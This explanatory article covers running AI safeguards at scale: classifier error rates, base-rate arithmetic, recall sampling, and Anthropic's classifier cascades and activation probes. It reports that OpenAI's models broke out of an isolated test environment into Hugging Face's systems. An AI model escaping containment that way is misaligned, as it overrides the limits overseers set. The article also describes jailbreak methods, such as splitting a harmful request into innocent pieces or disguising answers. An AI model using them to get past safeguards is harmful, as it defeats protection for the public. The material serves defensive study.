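# The Challenges of Running AI Safeguards at Large Scale

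## What are AI safeguards, and what changes when they run at scale?

AI safeguards are measures that prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system in use. They include training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests, filters that screen what people type and what the model writes back, rules of use, and staff who investigate suspected abuse. Much of the work comes before anyone uses the system. *Building safeguards for Claude*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude assistant, starts with writing policies, shaping the model's training and testing the model for harmful answers, then covers live enforcement and the search for new forms of misuse.

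Up to three organisations share these tasks. The developer trains the model. The deployer builds it into an application, such as a bank's help desk or a school's tutoring program. Often a cloud provider operates between them, hosting the model on its own computers and selling access to it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the term "inference provider" for such a company. One company can hold more than one role, as OpenAI does by training the models behind ChatGPT and running the application.

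### One request, step by step

Suppose a hardware retailer runs a shopping assistant on a model it rents through a cloud provider, and a customer asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Nearly everyone who asks this wants to avoid an accident, but a very few may want to make a toxic gas.

The deployer acts before the customer types anything. The retailer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and can use it to tell the model to discuss only the shop's products. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*, a help page for companies that build on Claude, suggests that deployers make customers sign up for an account, restrict them to a limited set of prompts, or confine the model to a fixed body of documents. The developer limits what deployers can do through its terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets additional guidelines for consumer-facing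 chatbots and products serving minors, and separate requirements for uses with an elevated risk of harm to individuals.

The customer's question then goes to the input check. Before the main model reads it, a model called a classifier scores how likely it is to break a rule. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts, and the action it takes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly released classifier, leaves both choices to the application, which may let the message through, block it, pass it to a larger model, ask the customer to clarify, log it, or send it to a person. A consumer chatbot and a company in a regulated sector may well set different thresholds on the same scores.

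Any of the three organisations may run an input check, and a message can pass through several checks. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, a default filter screens most customers' traffic, and a deployer needs Microsoft's approval to disable it, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn, the company's documentation site. The retailer can also add its own filter.

Blocking is the most common response to a flagged message. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguards in Southeast Asian languages, compared it with two gentler methods. One gives the model a cautionary instruction before it answers, and the other rewrites harmful content in the finished answer. Blocking made responses safer but sharply cut the share of requests that got a real answer, and the gentler methods did best overall. For example, a careful answer protects the customer with the bleach better than a refusal does.

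If the message gets through, it reaches the model. Developers use feedback from people or other AI systems to train the model to decline harmful requests, and every deployer inherits this training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the training as the first line of defence but not yet robust enough to stop all misuse. For that reason, developers now routinely put separate classifiers around their most capable models.

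The output check examines the answer before the customer sees it. It can catch problems the input check could not, because an innocent question can draw a dangerous answer. In *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for small language models, this stage ends with a recorded decision to release or block the answer. The deployer keeps the rules and thresholds in a configuration outside the model, so the retailer could tighten a rule without retraining anything. Developers and cloud providers run output checks too. Claude's output checks can also change the model's instructions mid-conversation to steer it away from harmful content, according to *Safeguarding Claude*, C# Corner's trade-press summary of Anthropic's practice.

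The exchange may leave a record, and the contract largely determines who holds it. The retailer can keep its own logs. Microsoft's *Data privacy* explains that on Azure, the company's systems and staff also analyse prompts and answers for harmful content and patterns of misuse. When an algorithm flags a possible violation, Microsoft may store a sample securely in the Azure customer's region, where one of its reviewers can read it. A post on Microsoft Tech Community says customers can apply to turn this monitoring off, after which Microsoft stores none of their prompts or answers. Turning it off protects confidential material, but Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* warns that detection may be less accurate when no person reviews the cases.

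Later review, then, means people read a small selection of what automated systems have flagged. According to an older Anthropic page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, the company's human reviewers audit those systems and decide the edge cases.

The last step is to act on an account, which may be the shopper's or the retailer's. The retailer can warn, slow down or suspend a shopper. The developer's customer is the retailer, so the developer's sanctions, which range from a warning to termination, affect the whole application unless the developer can tell shoppers apart. Anthropic therefore invites deployers to attach an ID for each end user, cryptographically hashed so that it does not reveal who the person is. A developer that runs its own application can act on its users' accounts directly. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end chats that show signs of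 a fixation on violence, and that the company may pause an account after several such chats. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of that year.

Engineers call these successive layers defence in depth, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extends the approach from research to public release. One reason is that in July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. It now also monitors most internal and external uses.

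An extra layer adds more protection when it misses different requests from the other layers. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of harmful requests get past both. If they miss the same requests, 10% still get past, so the second layer adds nothing. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) suggests that real layers may be close to the second case.

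### Four rates and a hundred messages

Operators use a few rates to describe how well a classifier works. Suppose 100 messages reach the retailer's assistant, 10 of them are harmful, and the input classifier flags 17.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

- **Base rate** is how common harmful messages are in the whole traffic: 10 of 100, or 10%.
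- **Recall** is the share of harmful messages that the classifier catches: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged messages that are in fact harmful: 8 of 17, or 47%.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that get flagged, but people often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong. Here the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless message in ten, yet more than half of its flags are mistakes because harmless messages far outnumber harmful ones. Harmful messages usually make up far less than 10% of real traffic, and precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls as they become rarer, even when the classifier has not changed.

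Moving the threshold improves some rates and worsens others. If the retailer raises it so that the classifier flags 6 of the harmful messages and 3 of the harmless ones, precision rises to 67% and the false positive rate drops to about 3%, but recall falls to 60%, so four harmful messages get through instead of two. No setting is correct for everyone, since a shop worried about annoying its customers and a laboratory supplier worried about a poisoning will reasonably choose different thresholds.

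Operators can measure these rates before relying on a new classifier by using a shadow deployment, in which the classifier runs on live traffic and the system records its decisions without acting on them. The flag rate, the share of traffic the classifier would have flagged, is available immediately. Precision takes longer to measure because people have to review a sample of the flagged messages. Recall is even harder to measure because it depends on the harmful messages the classifier missed, which nobody has identified.

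### Three kinds of scale

Everything described so far would work for one shop with a few hundred conversations a day. Large operators have to handle more traffic, more applications and faster change, and each of these makes a different small-scale practice stop working.

**Volume of traffic.** ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2, 2026, according to an OpenAI product head quoted in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). The best available figure for messages is less reliable. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a vendor's compilation, reports that OpenAI's latest disclosed figure is more than 2.5 billion a day.

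Having a person read every transcript is impractical at large scale. It is the best safeguard in a demonstration, because a careful reader notices things that no one thought to write a rule for. But at 30 seconds per message, one reader gets through 960 messages in an eight-hour shift, so reading ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages would take about 2.6 million readers every day. *Responsible Engineering*, a draft textbook chapter from Harvard Edge, puts the number of human reviewers in Meta's content moderation system at about 15,000, though it cites no source. At the same pace, that many reviewers would read about 0.6% of ChatGPT's messages.

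Even account bans, the last step in enforcement, are too numerous for people to consider one by one. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024, or roughly 6,000 a day, and the company's usage has grown a great deal since. Software has to make most of these decisions, and its designers have to find checks that need little enough computing power to run on everything.

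**Number of applications.** A large organisation with only moderate traffic may still run AI in hundreds of places, each with its own users, data and ways of failing. The best-documented case is the United States government, whose 2025 inventory, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 AI use cases at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). That averages 64 per agency. About half, 1,818, had reached deployment or a pilot (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026).

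One knowledgeable person can keep a list of three applications, know each system's owner and approve every change, but a list of thousands becomes unreliable. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* finds that agencies report on themselves, that some offices are unsure what to include, and that some entries lack an identifier for tracking them from year to year. Brookings also puts growth since 2024 at 69%, while the press coverage puts it at 105%. The Brookings figure implies about 2,130 use cases in 2024, about 370 more than the press count.

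The inventory is also incomplete by design. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that collects it, considers it "impracticable" to demand a separate report for every use of off-the-shelf commercial AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies certify those uses in consolidated form. This is sensible given the number of uses, but an organisation cannot easily apply one policy to applications it has not listed individually, or tell which of them a faulty model affects.

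**Speed of change.** OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol by the start of August 2026, according to 문's *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (2026). By the end of September it had added GPT-6.1 Sol, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), and had announced an assistant that runs on another new model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 only days before that announcement, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026). Those months were too busy to be a good basis for a yearly count, but even at half OpenAI's pace over that period, a deployer would face about six new models a year from a single supplier. The applications around the models change as well. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026) recaps more than 20 announcements from the company's developer event on September 29.

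Approving a system once no longer works when it runs at scale. For a demonstration, a team tests the system, fixes the problems it finds and signs it off, and people then see the same system the team tested. Kelly Trindel describes a similar habit in companies in *Managing The Machine Once It Leaves The Lab*. A procurement team examines a product's training data, performance and risk reports in detail, but once the contract is signed, the team files the paperwork and the staff who operate the tool start from scratch. Trindel works for Workday, which sells business software, and so has an interest in the subject, but the gap between procurement and operation is real.

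Safeguards that were adequate for one model can also be too weak for the next. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's risk framework. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, largely on its own. OpenAI had never placed a model at that level before, and it concluded that Astra needed stronger safeguards.

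## Why does a small error rate become a large problem?

Three numbers determine a classifier's precision: the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Out of N conversations, b × N are harmful, and the classifier catches r × b × N of them. The remaining (1 − b) × N are harmless, and it wrongly flags f × (1 − b) × N of those. Precision is the share of flags that are right, so N cancels out:

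precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

When harm is rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so the ratio of right flags to wrong ones is roughly r × b to f, where b is the base rate, r is the share of harmful cases flagged, and f is the false positive rate. Even a tiny false positive rate can therefore produce far more wrong flags than right ones if it is large relative to the base rate.

### A billion conversations a day

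A hypothetical company handles one billion conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, which is realistic for a good system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's filter against weapons-related requests flags 0.05% of production traffic.

The filter catches 9,500 of the 10,000 harmful conversations and misses 500. It also flags about 500,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 9,500 out of 509,500, or about 1.9%, so a reviewer working through the flags would read about 53 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

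At three minutes a case, reviewing every flag takes about 25,000 hours a day, or more than 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Fewer than 500 of those hours are spent on conversations that are actually harmful. Real review teams can be far smaller. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

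Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, hides the problem. The illustrative filter is 99.95% accurate, but a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate. This matters legally because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation without defining the word. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that regulators should read it as precision and recall, which stay informative when violations are rare.

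### Changing the base rate and the threshold

The next table keeps the same filter and the same billion conversations, and changes only how common harm is.

| Harmful share | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Precision | Review hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 950,000 | 500,000 | 66% | 72,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95,000 | 500,000 | 16% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,500 | 500,000 | 1.9% | 25,000 |
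| 1 in 1,000,000 | 950 | 500,000 | 0.2% | 25,000 |

As harm becomes rarer, precision falls sharply, while the review workload falls at first and then levels off at about 25,000 hours, the time it takes to review the harmless flags. If the company drove away nine out of ten abusers, going from the third row to the fourth, it would save less than 2% of its review hours. When harm is this rare, the amount of harmless traffic determines how many reviewers the company needs, so doubling its users would nearly double the work even if it attracted no new abusers.

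Moving the threshold has a much larger effect. The values for recall and false positive rate below are invented, since the trade-off between them differs for every classifier. The base rate is again 1 in 100,000.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | Precision | Review hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 0.5% | 100 | 5,000,000 | 0.2% | 250,000 |
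| Original | 95% | 0.05% | 500 | 500,000 | 1.9% | 25,000 |
| High | 80% | 0.005% | 2,000 | 50,000 | 14% | 2,900 |
| Very high | 50% | 0.0005% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 500 |

Better recall alone would barely improve precision. If the original filter caught every harmful conversation and its false positive rate stayed the same, precision would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate has to fall to about the base rate, which here means wrongly flagging roughly one harmless conversation in 100,000.

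Rates this small are also hard to measure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's filter raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, a sample of that size would contain two or three wrong flags. Measuring that rate to within a tenth of its value would require about 770,000 harmless conversations. Large operators can get that many through a shadow deployment, where the flag rate is almost the same as the false positive rate because nearly all traffic is harmless.

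### What repeated checks do to one user

A user cares about the chance of a wrong block in their own work, not the average over a billion conversations. If the filter checks each request and wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless ones, each harmless request has a 0.9995 probability of getting through. The chance that 1,000 in a row all get through is 0.9995 to the power of 1,000, or about 61%, so a user who sends 1,000 harmless requests has about a 39% chance of at least one wrong block.

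An agent carries out a task by calling a model repeatedly, and it can make 1,000 calls on one task, more than most people send in a week. A person who is wrongly blocked can rephrase the question, but an agent may stop with the task half done, and its owner may not notice until later. To keep the chance of a wrong block below 1% over 1,000 calls, the false positive rate has to be about 0.001%, fifty times lower than in the example.

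The calculation assumes that every request carries the same independent risk, which is unlikely. A filter for chemical weapons will probably wrongly block chemists far more often than cooks. Suppose an operator measures an overall false positive rate of 0.05%, but all of the wrong blocks fall on 1% of users, who send 1% of the requests. The false positive rate for those users is 5%, and after 14 requests each, more than half of them have been wrongly blocked at least once.

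### Blocking, escalating and logging

How many false positives an operator can accept depends on what happens after a flag.

Blocking needs the lowest error rate because each mistake directly affects someone who did nothing wrong. The rate can be much higher when a flag only triggers another automated check. Cunningham and colleagues describe an earlier two-stage version of Anthropic's filter in which a small classifier passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. Blocking 10% of a billion conversations would make the product useless, but rechecking them only takes more computing power.

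Escalation also raises the base rate for the next check. If that 10% contains nearly all of the 10,000 harmful conversations, about 1 in 10,000 escalated conversations is harmful, compared with 1 in 100,000 overall. A second filter with the same error rates as the illustrative one would then reach a precision of 16%. That figure is optimistic, because the harmless conversations that reach the second filter are the ones the first filter flagged, and they are probably harder to judge.

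Escalating to people is far more expensive. Sending 10% of the billion conversations to reviewers would take five million hours of work a day. Even so, some actions are serious enough to need a person every time. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature through which the company may alert a friend or relative chosen by the user if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. Automated systems flag conversations, but trained staff review every case before an alert goes out, aiming to finish in under an hour. OpenAI accepts that some alerts may still misjudge what the person is going through. The illustrative filter would produce about 21,000 flags an hour, and meeting the same target would require more than 1,000 reviewers on duty at all times. Trusted Contact's volume should be much lower because it covers only adults who have enrolled.

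Logging can tolerate the highest error rate, because a wrong entry blocks nobody at the time. But logs store private text, and a wrong entry can do harm later if someone acts on it. ChatGPT's safety summaries are somewhere between a log and an intervention. They are short notes about earlier signs of danger, which the model can consult in later conversations when a serious safety concern arises. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make the model respond too cautiously to someone, which is presumably one reason OpenAI keeps the notes only for a limited time.

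### Measuring recall when nobody has labelled the misses

To measure recall, an operator has to find out how many harmful conversations the filter missed. In the example, there are 500 misses among 999.5 million unflagged conversations, or about 1 in 2 million. A reviewer reading unflagged conversations at random, at three minutes each, would need 100,000 hours on average to find one miss.

Wei and colleagues point out that recall can be calculated from prevalence, the base rate measured on real traffic. Multiplying prevalence by total traffic gives the number of violations, and recall is the fraction of those violations that were caught. Measuring prevalence without labelling an enormous random sample is difficult, so they recommend stratified sampling. This method divides the traffic into groups by classifier score, samples the suspicious groups more heavily, and weights each group by its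 true size so that the heavier sampling does not distort the estimate.

Suppose that 400 of the 500 misses are among the million unflagged conversations with the highest scores. Reviewers read 50,000 of these, which takes 2,500 hours, and find about 20 misses. Because they read one in 20 conversations, they estimate that the group contains 400 misses. Chance alone gives that estimate a range of about 240 to 620. Finding 20 misses by random sampling that ignored the scores would have meant reading about 40 million conversations.

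The other 100 misses are scattered over some 998 million conversations that the filter scored low, so a sample of 50,000 from that group will almost certainly contain none. The operator then estimates recall at 96%, which is slightly too high. If the sample did contain one, that case would stand for about 20,000 conversations, and the estimate would drop to about 32%. The method is right on average, but any one estimate can be badly wrong when the filter consistently misses some kind of harm. Ranking the traffic with a different model that doesn't miss the same kinds of harm would help.

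A related method, importance sampling, gives each item its own chance of selection. *Low-Shot Validation*, a 2021 paper on rare categories, uses it to estimate a classifier's performance from few labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that Pinterest runs every day. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, and a small minimum ensures that any item can be selected. Pinterest then weights each sampled item by the inverse of that chance to remove the bias. A language model labels the sample at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. The system has run for more than a year, but Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders cannot check them.

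Labels bring back the base-rate problem, because whoever labels the sample also makes mistakes. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a labeller with a false positive rate of just 0.1% produces about as many false violations as real ones. A standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, can remove the expected error:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

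Here r and f are the labeller's recall and false positive rate. The correction works only if the operator knows f very precisely. The illustrative filter flags 0.05095% of traffic, and with f at 0.05% the formula correctly gives 1 in 100,000. An operator who believed f was 0.049% would get about 2 in 100,000, double the correct answer, and one who believed it was 0.051% would get a negative number.

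Labelling the same case several times reduces errors. If three reviewers each make mistakes on 10% of cases, independently, their majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. Pinterest checks its model's labels against majority votes of three people before it relies on a new measurement. When measured prevalence jumps, the company relabels the same sample and sends the cases that most affect the estimate to experts before treating the rise as real. Voting helps less when reviewers disagree about what the rule means, because more votes do not clarify the rule. Even specialists disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's answers in mental-health conversations were acceptable.

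Outsiders can look for misses by running test cases whose content they already know. For the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to a parent's account, and the parents' side received no alerts. According to ifeng's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), which draws on Reuters, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after the accounts are linked, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations ever produced an alert. The tests can show that the process from detection to the parent's phone sometimes fails, but a dozen scripted accounts cannot give a recall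 figure for real teenagers, particularly if one activation delay caused many of the failures.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis?

The most prominent published base rates for a chatbot come from OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations. The company defined the warning signs in detail, asked outside mental-health experts to review the definitions, and estimated how often the signs appear in ChatGPT traffic. The newsletter Platformer converted the shares into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

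| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added together to get a total.

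OpenAI described these figures as an initial analysis that might "change materially", and warned that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can have a large effect. It published no margin of error, sample size or error rates for its detection. It acknowledged that catching a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false positives. It compared the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

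Without the error rates of OpenAI's detector, readers cannot tell how many of the 1.2 million people were in danger. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.05% would mark 0.05% of messages even if no user had ever mentioned suicide, the same share OpenAI reported. The estimate is not necessarily too high, because OpenAI's detector may have a much lower false positive rate, and it surely misses people who hide their distress.

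OpenAI's later posts have not updated the shares. In February, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) raised the reported number of weekly users to more than 900 million, and the May post on safety summaries reported only improvements in tests. In August, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) was still using the 0.15% from the previous autumn, which at 900 million users comes to 1.35 million people a week. At the 1.2 billion weekly users that ChatGPT had reached by November, the same share would be 1.8 million. It is unknown whether the share has changed, and a new figure might not settle the question, because OpenAI has cautioned that changes in its methods may make future measurements hard to compare with past ones.

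## How can every request be checked at a bearable cost?

A filter can catch harm only in the conversations it reads, and a harm that appears once in 100,000 conversations could be in any of them. An operator therefore needs at least one check that covers all traffic, which uses computing power that could otherwise serve customers. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard approximation that each token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the learned numbers that make up a model). By that estimate, checking all traffic with a model as large as the main one would double the computation, while using a model a tenth of that size would add 10%.

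Smaller checkers also miss more attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that larger ones consistently caught more attacks at the same false positive rate. Anthropic has since published unusually detailed figures on its attempts to avoid this trade-off.

### A model on each side of the conversation

Constitutional Classifiers block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field and so could take an amateur through a long technical process. The classifiers are named after the "constitution" that Anthropic's staff write for training them, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. For example, explaining the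 properties of household chemicals is permitted, and acquiring restricted ones is forbidden. A language model without refusal training then writes example questions and answers for each category, and Anthropic varies them by translating, paraphrasing and adding known attack techniques. When the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples and retrain without waiting for real cases.

The 2025 design used one classifier to read the prompt and another to score the answer after every token. The second classifier stopped the answer as soon as the score crossed a threshold, so the user could still read along as the model wrote.

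An early prototype was very hard to break. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, but none of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which was too much for a commercial product.

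The researchers then widened the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the one used in the prototype. The new version blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A service handling a billion conversations a day would refuse 3.8 million more of them and need almost one additional machine for every four already serving customers.

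The evidence that the filters resist attack and the evidence that they rarely refuse harmless requests come from different versions. The red-teamers attacked the prototype, while the 0.38-point figure comes from a version that covered only chemical weapons and that nobody had attacked by hand. When Anthropic's researchers applied the improved method to the wider rules the red-teamers had faced, the resulting filter wrongly refused about 1.74% of production traffic, more than four times as much. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the 2025 system's costs and refusals had limited its practical use.

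### Reading the question and the answer together

Further testing also showed that each classifier could miss harm that was visible only in the whole conversation, because it checked only half of it. Attackers could break a harmful request into pieces that each looked innocent, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question.

Anthropic replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then reads the answer alongside it as the model writes. In new red-teaming, the company counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older two-classifier design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate per query fell by slightly more than half.

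These counts are small. Even if the two designs were equally hard to break, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The two designs also guarded different Claude models, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much. The time taken to develop the attacks is some evidence that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, and the testers estimated that these took 27 hours of work on average. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

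The improved design required 50% more computing than the older one, which had used a particularly small model to read answers. The new design used a larger model for this.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Most conversations are plainly harmless, and a large classifier is wasted on them. In a cascade, a cheap first stage reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive second stage. The average cost of checking one exchange is then:

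cost = c₁ + e × c₂

The average cost per request is c₁ + e × c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second stages and e is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates. In Anthropic's first cascade, the small first-stage classifier cost about a third as much as the second-stage one and escalated about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, the same share Cunningham and colleagues report.

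| Design | First-stage cost | Escalated | Total cost | First stage's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large classifier reads everything | none | none | 1.00 | none |
| Small classifier first | 0.33 | 10% | 0.43 | 77% |
| Small classifier first, fewer escalations | 0.33 | 5% | 0.38 | 87% |
| Probe first | about 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 | about 0% |

Halving the escalations, as in the third row, saves only about 12% because the small classifier still has to process every request, so large savings have to come from a cheaper first stage.

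The formula explains only part of Anthropic's saving at this step. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but a newer, better optimised second-stage classifier would have cut the cost threefold even without a cascade. The cascade itself therefore cut the cost by a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 the formula gives. Some of the gap may be due to rounding, since the published inputs are approximate.

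A cascade can also reduce recall, because the second stage never checks a harmful exchange that the first stage lets through. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its known attacks.

Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against the cascade, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. No attack in the paid programme got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

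### Why a probe costs almost nothing

To produce each token, the main model computes a long series of internal numbers called activations, which it normally discards. An external classifier has to process the text again from the beginning, but an activation probe reuses these numbers. It multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum, called a logit, is the probe's raw score, and a higher score means the exchange looks more harmful.

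For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the probe does one multiplication and one addition for each of 188,416 activations, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe also uses very little compute compared with the model it monitors.

Cunningham and colleagues found that this simple probe beat the small classifier from the first cascade and came close to the large one. They tested on about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. The probe worked best when it read all of the model's layers. However, it flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

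The probe also made different mistakes from the external classifiers. Its scores agreed less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. A combination of probe and classifier let through fewer attacks than either alone. In the final system, the score for an escalated exchange is 55% of the probe's logit plus 45% of the classifier's.

Only whoever runs the model can see its activations, so a retailer that rents a model through a cloud provider cannot add its own probe. A probe is also specific to the model whose activations it was trained on. Google DeepMind has built similar probes for its Gemini models.

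### Judging an answer before it is finished

A probe that runs while an answer is being generated scores every token, and one flag is enough to interrupt the user. A 1,000-token answer therefore has 1,000 chances of a false alarm. These chances are not independent, because neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, but a single odd word can still cause a spike. Anthropic changed the probe's training in two ways to deal with this.

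The first change was smoothing, which averages the logit over the last 16 tokens. Suppose the probe flags anything above zero, and in a harmless answer fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores +10. Without smoothing, the +10 would stop the answer, but the average is about −3.1, so the answer continues. Sixteen tokens in a row at +2 would trigger a flag because their average is above zero. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing only one number between tokens. Much longer windows made the probe worse.

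The other change concerns what the probe learns from its examples. Each training exchange has one label for the whole text, even if only the last paragraph is harmful. Consider two answers with the same innocent opening, one of which later turns dangerous. Ordinary training would tell the probe that the opening is harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and it would settle on a 50% chance of harm for words that are entirely innocent. Anthropic instead weights the training error at each token t by the probe's own smoothed logit there:

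weight at t = exp(z_t / τ) / sum of exp(z / τ) over all scored tokens

Here z_t is the smoothed logit at token t, and τ, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how sharply the weights concentrate on high scores. A token with a logit of +3 gets about 400 times the weight of one at −3. In a harmful exchange, the innocent opening therefore gets very little weight, and the probe can rate it harmless until the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, any token that the probe confidently rates as harmful gets most of the weight, so training penalizes the false alarms that would cut off an innocent user.

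Each change improved the probe, and the two together worked best. The comparison held the refusal rate on ordinary chats constant, so the benefit showed up as fewer successful attacks. An operator could instead raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms.

### What the final system achieved

Anthropic ran the probe-led cascade in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%. Because the first stage costs almost nothing, the formula gives a cost of 0.055, about one-eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues also report a roughly eightfold reduction.

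Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None of their attacks got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

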